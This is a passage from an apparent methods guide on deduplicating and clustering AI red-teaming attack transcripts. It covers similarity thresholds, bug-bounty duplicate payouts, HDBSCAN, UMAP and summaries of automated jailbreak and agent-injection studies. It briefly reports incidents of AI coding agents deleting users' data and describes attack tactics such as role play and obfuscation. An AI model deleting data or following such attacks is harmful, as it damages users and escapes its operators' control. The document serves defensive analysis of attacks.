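They first compared short summaries of the posts using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words and two-word phrases that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. These scores reflect shared vocabulary, so a score of 0.45 indicates a closer match than it would with most sentence encoders. Average linkage at this threshold reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups.

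The second stage was designed to find descriptions of the same event in different words. It merged two groups if they mentioned the same product and the same type of action, together spanned no more than 60 days, and had an average similarity of at least 0.15. The threshold can be this low only because the other conditions rule out most unrelated pairs. This step made 119 merges and left 690 groups.

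It also produced chains of merges that together exceeded the 60-day limit, because the limit applied to each merge but not to the finished group. Six posts about Claude deleting data described six separate events that happened to different users over 67 days. Five posts about the coding tool Replit covered 93 days.

In the third stage, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They split the group of six Claude posts into six incidents and the group of five Replit posts into five, and merged two groups that described the same event. These changes added a net eight groups, for a final count of 698. Their software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 for this "manual review", so a language model apparently did at least part of it.

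The review may have split the Replit group too far. According to the researchers' descriptions, one of the five posts is a later report of a database deletion already in the group, and another is a follow-up on a codebase that Replit had wiped. Counting each of those events once would give 696 incidents. The difference is tiny, but it shows why a team should check splits as well as merges. The researchers did not review groups of two posts, each of which can hide at most one incident if wrongly merged.

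Attack transcripts could go through similar stages. The tool call would replace the product and action, and the contestant or scenario could replace the date. Two reworded attacks that call the same tool with the same arguments are more likely to be copies than two that only have similar embeddings.

#### Testing several thresholds

Before labelling any pairs, a team can count how many transcripts it would remove at several thresholds. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that accept both images and text, does this with the following measure, where |*C*| is the size of a group and *N* is the total number of prompts:

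redundancy = sum of (|*C*| − 1) over all groups / *N*

For attacks from one automated method, IDEATOR, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces measured redundancy eightfold, from 1.76% to 0.22%, with 0.81% at 0.85. For attacks on the model Qwen3.5-27B, the same increase reduces it only from 12.86% to 12.55%. Nearly all the matches there must score above 0.90, so any threshold in this range removes almost the same prompts.

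The count can be stable even when the matches are wrong. *PHANTOM* left out attacks from a method that hides the harmful request in the image, because their text follows a shared template and would have scored close to 100% whatever the request. Agent attacks can cause the same problem if the program compares only the template and the request is elsewhere in the transcript.

### Weighting instead of cutting

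Any fixed threshold gives different results for pairs with almost the same score. With a threshold of 0.80, a pair scoring 0.801 counts as one attack and a pair scoring 0.799 counts as two. *CuraWeb* replaces the fixed threshold with a weighted vote for pairs scoring between 0.90 and 1.00, because a fixed threshold removed too many useful documents near the boundary.

If a team only needs a fair count, it may not have to remove anything. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models resist attack, gives less weight to jailbreaks that resemble others. It describes each jailbreak by the building blocks it combines, ignores blocks that every jailbreak contains, and uses the Jaccard similarity of the remaining blocks. If *w*ᵤ is the weight of jailbreak *u* and *ρ*ᵤᵥ is the similarity of *u* and *v*, the effective number of jailbreaks is

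*N* = (sum of all *w*ᵤ)² / (sum of *w*ᵤ*w*ᵥ*ρ*ᵤᵥ over all *u* and *v*)

The sum in the denominator includes each jailbreak paired with itself, for which *ρ* is 1. For three jailbreaks with a weight of 1 each, the result is 9/3, or 3, if they have nothing in common. If two of them share half their blocks and the third is unrelated, the result is 9/4, or 2.25. If those two are identical, it is 9/5, or 1.8, which is slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct jailbreaks still has twice the weight of the other.

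Cosine similarity could replace *ρ* for ordinary transcripts, but the team would first have to subtract the baseline score for unrelated pairs, which is often well above zero. The effective number helps with statistics but does not shorten a reading list, which still requires a decision about each transcript.

### What a wrong merge costs a contributor

In a bug bounty, duplicate decisions affect what researchers earn. 0DIN's terms, updated in October 2026, set maximum bounties of $500 for low-severity findings, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. For medium severity and above, researchers who report the same flaw within seven days of the first submission split the bounty. If their reports differ in quality, the split is based on the value of the weaker one, and the stronger one earns an additional amount. For low severity, the first reporter receives the full bounty,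 the second 50% and the third 20%, while later reporters receive only credit.

Suppose two researchers report different high-severity flaws three days apart, each worth $5,000. If 0DIN wrongly treats the reports as duplicates, each researcher receives only $2,500. If the second report instead arrives ten days after the first, the second researcher presumably receives nothing, because the terms require a finding to be previously unreported and allow sharing only within seven days. For a severe flaw, the loss could reach $15,000.

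For low-severity findings, the first researcher loses nothing, but the second receives $250 instead of $500 and the third receives $100. A fourth researcher with a genuinely new finding would receive no money.

A missed duplicate costs 0DIN money. In the high-severity example, it would pay $10,000 for a flaw worth $5,000. A wrong merge would cost a researcher the same $5,000, but the researcher would find it hard to object, because submissions are confidential during validation and the researcher is unlikely to have seen the other report.

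0DIN's staff evaluate the bounties, so they need not rely on a similarity score alone to identify duplicates. At a threshold of 0.70, five of the 13 flagged test pairs were not duplicates, which is far too many for automatic decisions about pay but may be acceptable for a list that staff check. A lower threshold could even be better for such a list, since staff can reject a false match but will not see a duplicate that the encoder fails to flag.

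### Calibrating a threshold

A team can choose its own threshold with a day or two of labelling. The first step is to define what counts as the same attack for the task, including whether translations count and whether a changed request makes a new attack. Without this definition, labellers will disagree about pairs such as T5 and T6 for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

The team then scores all the pairs, divides them into bands by similarity, and draws a random sample from each band. It samples by band because duplicates are rare. In the earlier example of 300 duplicates among 7 million pairs, a random sample of 1,000 from all the pairs would most likely contain none.

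Large templates can dominate the sample. The arena's group of 63 attacks alone forms 1,953 pairs, so it makes sense to limit how many come from any one group or contestant.

Labellers should see the pairs in random order and without the similarity scores, because a high score could persuade them that two texts match. At least two people should label some of the same pairs, so that their disagreements reveal where the written definition is unclear.

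In this invented example, a team with 5,000 transcripts labels 100 pairs from each of four similarity bands. It estimates that reading an unnecessary copy takes two minutes and checking a pair takes one. It counts a wrong merge as 18 minutes lost, to allow for the risk of hiding a real weakness. The last three columns give the average loss per pair in minutes.

| Similarity | Pairs | Duplicates in sample of 100 | Merge automatically | Keep apart | Check |
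|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 95 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 1,000 | 60 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 6,000 | 10 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 60,000 | 0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In the 0.80–0.90 band, for example, 40% of automatic merges would be wrong, wasting an average of 7.2 minutes per pair (0.4 × 18). Keeping the pairs apart would leave 60% of them as unnecessary copies, wasting an average of 1.2 minutes per pair (0.6 × 2). Checking the pairs takes less time than either, so the team should merge pairs above 0.90 automatically, check those between 0.80 and 0.90, and keep the rest apart.

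Without the option of checking, merging is worthwhile when the probability *p* that a pair is a duplicate satisfies

*p* > cost of a wrong merge / (cost of a wrong merge + cost of a missed one)

Here the result is 18/20, or 0.9. If both errors were equally bad, the result would be 0.5, and the team would merge everything above a similarity of 0.80. The team has to judge how bad a wrong merge is, but writing that judgement down lets others see why it chose the threshold.

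Checking the 1,000 uncertain pairs would take one person about 17 hours. A language model could check them first, provided the team has tested it on the labelled pairs. 0DIN recommends a similar approach for SusFactor, in which scores above a strict threshold are blocked automatically and people review medium scores.

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because most of the missed duplicates may be in the lower bands, which are very large. The team's sample suggests about 980 duplicates above 0.80 and another 600 between 0.70 and 0.80. If there are none below that, the procedure finds 62% of them. But finding no duplicates among 100 pairs from the 0.60–0.70 band is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. That would mean about 2,200 duplicates in the band and a recall of 26%. Labelling 1,000 pairs in that band and finding none would reduce the upper limit to about 220 duplicates.

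The team can also test recall directly by asking someone to reword and translate a few dozen attacks and scoring each copy against its original. The test covers only the kinds of copy that person thinks of, but it would quickly show whether pairs like T1 and T7 fall below the threshold.

The team should set aside half of the labelled pairs to measure error rates after choosing a threshold. All pairs from the same template should be on the same side of the split. The team should then inspect the finished groups, since a chain of acceptable pairs can still join transcripts that are not similar to each other. Looking at the lowest-scoring pair in each large group is a fast way to find such a chain.

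The team needs to set a new threshold whenever it changes the encoder. The best thresholds for the five encoder versions that 0DIN fine-tuned were 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70, even though all five had the same purpose and were tested on the same pairs. The team can reuse its existing labels because they describe the attacks rather than the scores, and rescoring the old pairs takes only minutes. However, it should also label a fresh sample from the new encoder's top bands, since some pairs there may come from a band that it hardly sampled before. The team should repeat this check after changing the clean-up step or making large additions to the collection.

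## Clustering the transcripts that remain

After a team merges the copies, thousands of transcripts may remain, each representing a different attack. Clustering sorts them into groups that a reviewer can browse, such as forged notices, role plays or requests to move money. Most published work uses either k-means, which puts every transcript into one of a preset number of groups, or HDBSCAN, which forms groups where transcripts are densely packed and can leave isolated ones ungrouped.

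### K-means

K-means starts with *k* centres, often picked at random. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between embeddings and their centres. Different starting centres can give different results, so programs usually run k-means several times and keep the result with the smallest sum.

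Suppose seven new transcripts, A to G, have embeddings that differ in only one number:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 25 |

There are two groups of three and one isolated transcript. K-means finds this arrangement if the team asks for three clusters. If the team asks for two, the best solution puts G with D, E and F, for a total squared distance of 157, compared with 160 for leaving G alone and grouping the other six. The centre of the cluster containing G is 14.5, which is higher than D, E or F, so it describes none of its members well.

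### How HDBSCAN finds crowded regions

HDBSCAN builds on the connected components used to group duplicates. It finds the components at every possible distance threshold, rather than just one, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of thresholds.

*Fast conformational clustering of extensive molecular dynamics simulation data* (2023), a chemistry paper, describes HDBSCAN as a more robust version of single-linkage clustering, which links the closest pairs first and lets chains form.

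The extra sturdiness comes from a change to the distances. The core distance of a transcript is the distance to its *m*-th nearest neighbour, where *m* is a setting called minimum samples. It is small in a crowded region and large in an empty one. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance *d*(*a*, *b*) with the mutual reachability distance, which *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) defines as

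max(core(*a*), core(*b*), *d*(*a*, *b*))

With *m* = 2, the seven transcripts have these core distances:

| Transcript | Two nearest neighbours | Core distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | B at 1, C at 2 | 2 |
| B | A at 1, C at 1 | 1 |
| C | B at 1, A at 2 | 2 |
| D | E at 2, F at 4 | 4 |
| E | D at 2, F at 2 | 2 |
| F | E at 2, D at 4 | 4 |
| G | F at 12, E at 14 | 14 |

The distance between F and G rises from 12 to max(4, 14, 12), or 14. The distance between C and D stays at 7 because both core distances are smaller than 7. Isolated transcripts therefore move further from everything else, which makes them less likely to connect two groups.

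Next, the algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the transcripts with the smallest total distance. Here the links are A–B and B–C at 2, D–E and E–F at 4, C–D at 7, and F–G at 14. *Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies* (2017) explains that this tree is enough to find the groups at every distance. For the arena's 271,588 attempts, the tree would have 271,587 links instead of one for each of the 36.9 billion pairs.

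The algorithm then removes the links, longest first:

1. Removing F–G at 14 separates G from the other six.
2. Removing C–D at 7 leaves two groups, A–B–C and D–E–F.
3. Removing the links at 4 breaks up D–E–F.
4. Removing the links at 2 breaks up A–B–C.

Most removals in a large collection only detach a stray transcript or two. HDBSCAN simplifies the resulting hierarchy with a second setting, the minimum cluster size. According to *FISHDBC* (2019), which describes a variant of the algorithm, a split counts only if both parts have at least that many members. Otherwise, the larger part continues as the same cluster and the strays drop out. With a minimum of 3, losing G does not count as a split, but the division at 7 does. The simplified hierarchy is called the condensed tree, and in this example it has a single cluster that divides into two.

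The last step is to decide which level of the tree to report. HDBSCAN converts each distance into a density, *λ* = 1/distance, and gives each cluster a stability score:

stability = sum over members of (*λ* when the member leaves − *λ* when the cluster forms)

A–B–C forms at a distance of 7 and breaks up at 2, so its stability is 3 × (1/2 − 1/7), or 1.07. D–E–F also forms at 7 but breaks up at 4, so its stability is 3 × (1/4 − 1/7), or 0.32. The parent cluster starts at *λ* = 0, loses G at *λ* = 1/14 and loses the other six transcripts at *λ* = 1/7, so its stability is 1/14 + 6/7, or 0.93. The two smaller clusters have a combined stability of 1.39, which is higher than the parent's, so HDBSCAN reports them and leaves G as a noise point, a transcript that belongs to no cluster.

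DBSCAN, an older related method, uses one fixed distance for the whole collection. If a crowded spot again needs two neighbours within that distance, DBSCAN would find A–B–C at a distance of 1 but treat D, E and F as noise. At any distance from 2 to just under 7, it would find both groups. In a real collection, there may be no single distance that suits both a tight group of forged notices and a looser group of emotional stories. HDBSCAN can choose a different distance for each branch of the tree.

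### What the settings do

Besides minimum samples and minimum cluster size, many teams set a merging distance, below which HDBSCAN ignores any split. Malzer and Baum introduced it in their 2019 paper on hybrid cluster selection to stop HDBSCAN from dividing crowded regions into many tiny clusters.

| Change to the example | Result for A to G | Usual effect of raising the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size from 3 to 4 | No clusters, because neither group of three is large enough | Fewer and larger clusters, with small groups absorbed or left as noise |
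| Minimum samples from 2 to 3 | No clusters, because each grouped transcript's third neighbour is in the other group | More noise, with clusters only in the most crowded regions |
| Merging distance from 0 to 8 | A to F form one cluster, if the software allows a single cluster | Fewer small clusters in crowded regions |

The documentation for hdbscan, a widely used Python version, advises setting the minimum cluster size to the smallest group that the user would call a cluster. Minimum samples takes the same value unless the user sets it separately. In one of the documentation's examples, raising the minimum cluster size to 60 leaves only two clusters. Some of the lost groups probably had more than 60 members, but the higher value for minimum samples turned them into noise. A team that wants larger clusters without more noise should set the two values separately.

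Setting minimum samples to 1 removes the protection against stray transcripts. Each transcript's core distance is then the distance to its nearest neighbour, which can never exceed its distance to any other transcript, so every mutual reachability distance equals the ordinary distance. The clustering is then based on plain single linkage, which tends to form chains.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write rules for detecting malware, then clustered the rules to remove duplicates. To test a clustering, they picked one rule at random from each cluster and measured how much of the following month's malware those rules caught. If every cluster contained only duplicates, those rules should catch nearly as much as the full set.

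| Minimum cluster size | Minimum samples | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 93.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 93.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 93.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 31.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 93.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 86.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 90.3% |

The collapse probably happened because the stability scores shifted in favour of a few huge clusters, so the sample contained very few rules. The identical results at 8 and 10 fit this explanation, since clusters that large would pass either minimum. It is also unsafe to test two values and assume a smooth trend between them, because results dropped at a minimum samples value of 4 and recovered at 5.

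By contrast, Saul and colleagues caught between 93.0% and 93.8% whether they clustered the rules' names, descriptions or code, and whether they used embeddings or overlapping sequences of letters and words. A red team could run a similar test by taking one transcript per cluster and checking how many of the known requests and techniques are still in the sample.

### Why UMAP often comes first

Density-based clustering is difficult on embeddings with thousands of dimensions because unrelated texts tend to be about equally far apart. The cosine similarity between two random directions in *n* dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.125 for 64 dimensions but only 0.018 for 3,072. Real embeddings are less uniform than random directions, but the same effect makes dense regions harder to tell from sparse ones.

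UMAP reduces each embedding to a handful of numbers while trying to keep close neighbours together. The topic-modelling tool BERTopic, for example, runs UMAP before HDBSCAN by default. UMAP first finds each transcript's nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives the link from *a* to a neighbour *b* a weight:

*w* = exp(−(*d*(*a*, *b*) − *ρ*) / *σ*)

Here *ρ* is the distance from *a* to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets *σ* for each transcript so that the weights of its links add up to a fixed total. It then arranges the transcripts in the smaller space by pulling linked ones together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

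The formula removes most of the information about density. If one group of transcripts is ten times more spread out than another but has the same shape, *d*, *ρ* and *σ* are all ten times larger and the weights are identical, so UMAP will tend to draw both groups at the same size. Every transcript's nearest neighbour also has *d* = *ρ*, which gives a weight of exp(0), or 1, however far away it is. In the example, the link from G to F would be as strong as the link from A to B, although it is twelve times longer. An isolated transcript that HDBSCAN would have left as noise may therefore end up beside a cluster it has little to do with.

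Another way to shorten an embedding is to keep only its first numbers. In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2026) clustered software crash reports using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers. The model is trained to put the most important information first, so they kept only the first 64, which improved their results. Truncation loses fine detail, but it doesn't rescale each neighbourhood separately as UMAP does. It works only with encoders trained for it.

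### Reading a two-dimensional map

UMAP is best known for drawing maps with one dot per transcript. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes two such maps from Gray Swan's earlier competition. The first shows all the successful attacks, with one colour for attacks typed directly to the agent and another for indirect injections. The second enlarges the attacks that got an agent to purchase a forbidden item and colours them by DBSCAN cluster. The organisers say these clusters roughly match broader attack strategies.

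Such a map is a good way to find transcripts worth opening, but the sizes of its islands and the gaps between them are unreliable. A large island may contain many attacks or just a few that UMAP spread out. The gaps are even less reliable because UMAP uses only the distances between neighbours, so two islands on opposite sides of the map could be more alike than two that nearly touch. In a map of all the arena's attempts, UMAP's default setting would use only 15 of the 271,587 distances from each attempt.

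UMAP can also break a continuous range of attacks into separate islands, particularly when the number of neighbours is small. Because the layout involves random choices, a second run may arrange the islands differently. The paper doesn't specify whether DBSCAN coloured the second competition map using the original embeddings or the map's coordinates. The colours would be stronger evidence if it used the embeddings, because colours based on the coordinates would match the islands automatically.

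The organisers based their claim that some attacks work in many situations on the embeddings of single-turn attacks, not on the map. They linked attacks with different target behaviours if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.9. Each group they reported covered at least five behaviours and two models. A team can check any pattern on a map in the same way. If two islands look far apart, the team can use the original embeddings to compare the average similarity between them with the average similarity inside each one.

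### Clustering the output of an automated attacker

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few full sets of HDBSCAN settings for attack data. The paper's system draws on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics collected by the WildTeaming project. It combines a request with a tactic, has a language model write the attack, and uses the outcome to choose which combinations to try next. A "subtle" version explores widely, while an "aggressive" version concentrates on combinations that have already worked.

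After 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, Zymet and colleagues clustered the successful requests and tactics separately. Separating a request from its tactic is usually difficult, but the system had already stored them as separate texts. They set both the minimum cluster size and the minimum samples to 15, and the merging distance to 0.25.

The subtle version produced 14 clusters of requests and 9 of tactics. The largest request cluster, on mental health, made up 23.6% of the total, followed by fraud and cybercrime at 18.0% and medical misinformation at 14.5%. Among the tactics, fictional framing made up 30.8%, role play 26.7% and obfuscation 22.3%. The aggressive version produced 24 request clusters, which were narrower and more concentrated on medical subjects.

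It would be easy to read the increase from 14 to 24 as greater variety, but other figures in the paper point the other way:

| Against Llama-3-70B | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between requests | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Request clusters | 14 | 24 |

The aggressive version succeeded with fewer different requests, and those requests were more alike. Zymet and colleagues attribute the extra clusters to the larger number of successes, since more groups can reach the fixed minimum cluster size of 15. Repetition may also have contributed if the repeats stayed in the data. The aggressive version used each successful request about four times on average, and a single request used 15 times could form a cluster by itself. Removing copies before clustering prevents this.

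The merging distance of 0.25 is hard to reuse because its meaning depends on the distance measure, which the paper does not state. If 0.25 is a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), it corresponds to a similarity of 0.75. If it is the straight-line distance between normalised embeddings, then

|*a* − *b*|² = 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*)

and it corresponds to a similarity of 0.97. Zymet and colleagues also used UMAP to reduce their embeddings to 10 numbers for the part of the system that learns. If they clustered those shorter embeddings, 0.25 has no fixed equivalent in similarity at all.

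### Software crashes as a test with known answers

Crash reports are a better test of clustering algorithms than attack transcripts are, because the correct groups are known. Automated testing tools feed a program many strange inputs and can produce thousands of crashes from one bug. Herter and colleagues used about 327,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. For each crash, they embedded two versions of the stack trace (the list of functions running at the time) and an error report, then added the three embeddings.

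A bug may have caused only one crash, so they used the lowest possible settings, a minimum cluster size of 2 and minimum samples of 1. These settings tend to produce many tiny clusters, so the merging distance became the main control. Their program tries many distances and keeps up to ten clusterings with the best density scores. These scores compare how crowded the clusters are with how empty the space between them is. From these clusterings, the program keeps the ones that persist over the widest range of distances, then picks the one with the fewest clusters.

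They measured purity, the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their cluster, and inverse purity, which is high when each bug's crashes are in the same cluster. The F-measure combines the two ideas. The table gives averages over the 14 programs.

| Algorithm | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN with a merging distance | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| DBSCAN | 97% | 95% | 94% |
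| K-means | 93% | 93% | 89% |

HDBSCAN and DBSCAN were effectively tied, and k-means was somewhat worse. K-means split the crashes from one program with a single bug into 20 clusters, and it grouped six bugs from another program into two clusters. But on an audio program with five bugs, k-means scored 100% and HDBSCAN scored 71%. Herter and colleagues chose the number of clusters for k-means by silhouette score, with a maximum of 100, so the comparison also tests that way of choosing the number.

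F-measure can favor a useless clustering when one group dominates the data, which the averages don't show. For a program with eight bugs, HDBSCAN produced 22 clusters and scored 68%. DBSCAN put every crash into one cluster, which is useless to a developer, but scored 74% because one bug caused most of the crashes. The same could happen with a red-teaming collection dominated by one technique.

One reason for preferring fewer clusters does not apply to attacks. Herter and colleagues argue that a bug hidden by a wrong merge will probably reappear in the next round of testing. But a public contest may run only once, so a technique missed in a large cluster might not turn up again until a real attacker uses it.

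### K-means or HDBSCAN for attacks

The three studies used quite different HDBSCAN settings:

| Study | Items clustered | Minimum cluster size | Minimum samples | Merging distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zymet and colleagues | Successful requests and tactics | 15 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Herter and colleagues | Software crashes | 2 | 1 | Chosen by search |
| Saul and colleagues | Malware detection rules | 3 (main text) or 4 (appendix) | 1 (main text) or 2 (appendix) | None given |

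The low values come from the two studies meant to remove duplicates, where even a pair matters. Both also kept each noise point as its own group. Zymet and colleagues wanted an overview of themes, so a group of two would be a distraction.

This difference in purpose also affects the choice of algorithm. Copies form tight groups separated by gaps, which HDBSCAN is designed to find. Themes often have no gaps between them. For example, attacks can range from a story about a hurried colleague to one about an emergency to a threat, with plausible attacks at every point between. On a continuum like this, HDBSCAN may report one huge cluster, or a few dense clusters and a lot of noise. K-means will divide the collection into manageable parts, but the boundaries will be arbitrary.

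Clio, a system by Tamkin and colleagues, uses k-means to group ordinary conversations. It can produce thousands of small clusters, which it then organises into a hierarchy using k-means again and a language model, with a few dozen categories at the top. The arbitrary boundaries that k-means draws matter less in this design, because a theme split between two clusters can be regrouped one level up.

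Removing copies before clustering makes attack transcripts more like Clio's conversations. A template with 63 versions forms a dense region in the raw collection, but becomes a single point when one representative replaces them all. HDBSCAN can then find only regions where many different attacks share an idea, which is usually what a reviewer wants from an overview. However, it will find fewer clusters and more noise, and a minimum cluster size chosen for the raw collection will be too high.

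The evidence does not show which algorithm is better for grouping transcripts by attack theme. HDBSCAN did better in the crash study, but the task there was removing duplicates, and Zymet and colleagues did not compare HDBSCAN with any other algorithm. K-means on the representatives is a reasonable choice when an overview must include every transcript, and HDBSCAN is reasonable when the aim is to find groups of unusually similar attacks.

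### Looking for regions where attacks succeed

A cluster of similar attacks is more useful to a model's developer if the attacks tend to work. In 2023, Kour and colleagues compared four ways of finding such clusters. They scored each response for harmlessness from 0 to 1, where a low score means a successful attack.

The simplest method, cluster-and-filter, runs HDBSCAN on all the attacks and keeps the clusters with the lowest median scores. It can miss a small group of successes inside a large cluster of failures. Filter-and-cluster removes the failures first, then clusters the rest. This finds the small group, but it can make a popular technique look effective. If 50 successful attacks form a tight cluster and 1,950 similar attacks failed, the technique's success rate is only 2.5%, below the arena's average of 3.2%.

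The third method changes the distance between two attacks by adding their harmlessness scores, *h*:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = cosine distance + 0.1 × (*h*ₐ + *h*ᵦ)

Two fully successful attacks at a cosine distance of 0.1 stay at that distance, while two complete failures move from 0.1 to 0.3. The failures become too spread out to form clusters.

The fourth method, homogeneity-preserving clustering, starts with each attack alone and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It blocks a merge if the scores in the two groups differ too much. For groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with average scores *m*₁ and *m*₂, the test Kour and colleagues used is equivalent to

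*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² < 0.01

The merging rule becomes stricter as groups grow. Two single attacks can merge if their scores differ by less than 0.14, but two groups of ten can merge only if their averages differ by less than 0.045.

The table gives the harmlessness of the five most vulnerable clusters that each method found.

| Model | Cluster-and-filter | Filter-and-cluster | Changed distance | Homogeneity-preserving |
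|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpt-instruct | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| flan-ul2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| gpt-neoxt | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| falcon | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| llama-2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The fourth method found the most harmful clusters for four of the five models. But the comparison favored it, because it used the scores to form the clusters and produced many more of them. The five lowest averages among many small groups will be low partly by chance. A fairer test would find the regions using half the attacks and measure the success rate on the other half.

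Kour and colleagues also compared the clusters with seven categories of harm, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The fourth method scored between 0.16 and 0.33, the highest for every model except flan-ul2, where cluster-and-filter reached 0.18. Agreement was modest throughout, though a vulnerable region may well span more than one harm category.

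The models in this study are long out of date, but the methods still apply. If a collection records only success or failure, every score is 0 or 1. The fourth method will then never merge a success with a failure, so it has the same weakness as filter-and-cluster. Running each attack several times and using the share of successes as its score would give the method the intermediate scores it needs.

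### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, while HDBSCAN's settings affect that number indirectly. A common approach is to try several numbers and keep the one with the best silhouette score. The score is higher for compact, well-separated clusters, so it gives little guidance when the data forms a continuum.

Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, propose judging clusters by their names. The idea comes from linguistic research on how a language's colour words balance precision against the effort of learning many words. Miller and Alexander took seven sets of Twitter biographies, collected around American political events, and divided each into 2 to 50 clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents clusters as overlapping clouds of points. A language model named the clusters and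 then, for each clustering, had to match 1,000 biographies to the names.

Accuracy fell as the number of clusters grew, as expected with more names to choose from. Adjusted mutual information, which measures agreement between the true and guessed clusters and corrects for chance, peaked at around 20 clusters. Miller and Alexander compared both measures with the results for random groups and ranked every number of clusters on each measure. The two rankings crossed several times between 16 and 22 clusters, a range they call a "Goldilocks zone".

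The crossing point is weak evidence for a general optimum because it depends on the range of cluster counts tested. One ranking mostly worsened with more clusters and the other mostly improved. Two rankings that run in exactly opposite directions from 2 to 50 clusters will cross at the midpoint, 26, and extending the test to 100 clusters would move the crossing to 51. The peak near 20 does not have this problem, but it comes from short biographies of people interested in politics, and nothing suggests that attack transcripts have the same number of natural groups.

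The matching test is more useful than the number. If a language model cannot match a transcript to the correct one of two named clusters, the team may have split one theme in two or chosen poor names. The test works for clusters from any algorithm.

Reading time also limits how many clusters reviewers can cover. If they read ten transcripts per cluster at two minutes each, one person can get through 120 clusters in a 40-hour week. The exact number of clusters matters less with a hierarchy like Clio's, since reviewers can start with a few dozen broad groups and open the ones that look serious.

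Whatever number of clusters a team chooses, it should repeat the clustering with different random starts and with a tenth of the transcripts left out. An adjusted Rand index close to 1 between runs means the groups are stable. A group that disappears in the next run is not worth reporting as a finding, though stable groups can also be useless.

### Run time and memory

K-means compares each transcript with each cluster centre in every round. For the arena's 271,588 attempts and 1,000 clusters, one round takes about 272 million comparisons, less than 1% of what comparing all pairs would take. Storing a 1,024-number embedding for each attempt would take about 1.1 gigabytes. Doubling the collection doubles both the comparisons and the storage if the number of clusters stays the same. Keeping the average cluster size fixed also requires doubling the number of clusters, which quadruples the comparisons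 per round.

HDBSCAN in its simplest form computes the distance between every pair, so doubling the collection quadruples the work. Storing those distances for the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's earlier competition would take about 6.5 terabytes. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) describes a way to build the spanning tree without computing every distance. The method organises the points into nested regions and skips pairs of regions too far apart to contain the next link. It works best with few dimensions, which is another reason to shorten embeddings first. The hdbscan software also accepts an approximate tree by default, which is faster but may give slightly worse clusters, according to its *API Reference*.

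The shortcut depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Cosine distance does not satisfy this rule, so Herter and colleagues normalised their embeddings and used straight-line distance, which ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance.

They also saved time by building each spanning tree only once. The merging distance affects only the final selection, so their program can test many values on the same tree. It can also reuse the tree for different minimum cluster sizes, as long as minimum samples stays fixed. Changing minimum samples alters the core distances, so the program has to build a new tree.

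Producing the embeddings can take longer than clustering them. Herter and colleagues processed their whole crash collection in 39 minutes with an embedding model on their own graphics processor. With OpenAI's batch service, this took up to ten hours, mostly waiting for embeddings. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a complete Clio run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

K-means suits collections that keep growing, because a program can assign each new transcript to the nearest existing centre. With HDBSCAN, new transcripts can change the core distances of old ones and merge clusters that were separate. *FISHDBC* offers an incremental version of HDBSCAN. With either algorithm, a team that tracks clusters from month to month should store the membership lists, since a cluster with the same name may no longer contain the same attacks.

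## Naming clusters with topic-modelling tools and language models

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups, so a reviewer has to open some transcripts to learn what cluster 212 contains. Good names let the reviewer skip most of that reading, but a misleading name can hide an attack as effectively as a wrong merge. Topic-modelling tools can pick out each cluster's most distinctive words, or a language model can write a name.

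### Keyword lists from BERTopic

BERTopic is a free topic-modelling program that sorts documents by subject and lists typical words for each subject. It embeds the documents, reduces the embeddings' dimensions with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN and then scores the words in each cluster (Grootendorst, 2022). The scoring doesn't use the embeddings, so a team can apply it to clusters from any algorithm.

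To score the words, BERTopic joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text. The score of word *t* in cluster *c* is

*W* = tf(*t*, *c*) × log(1 + *A* / tf(*t*))

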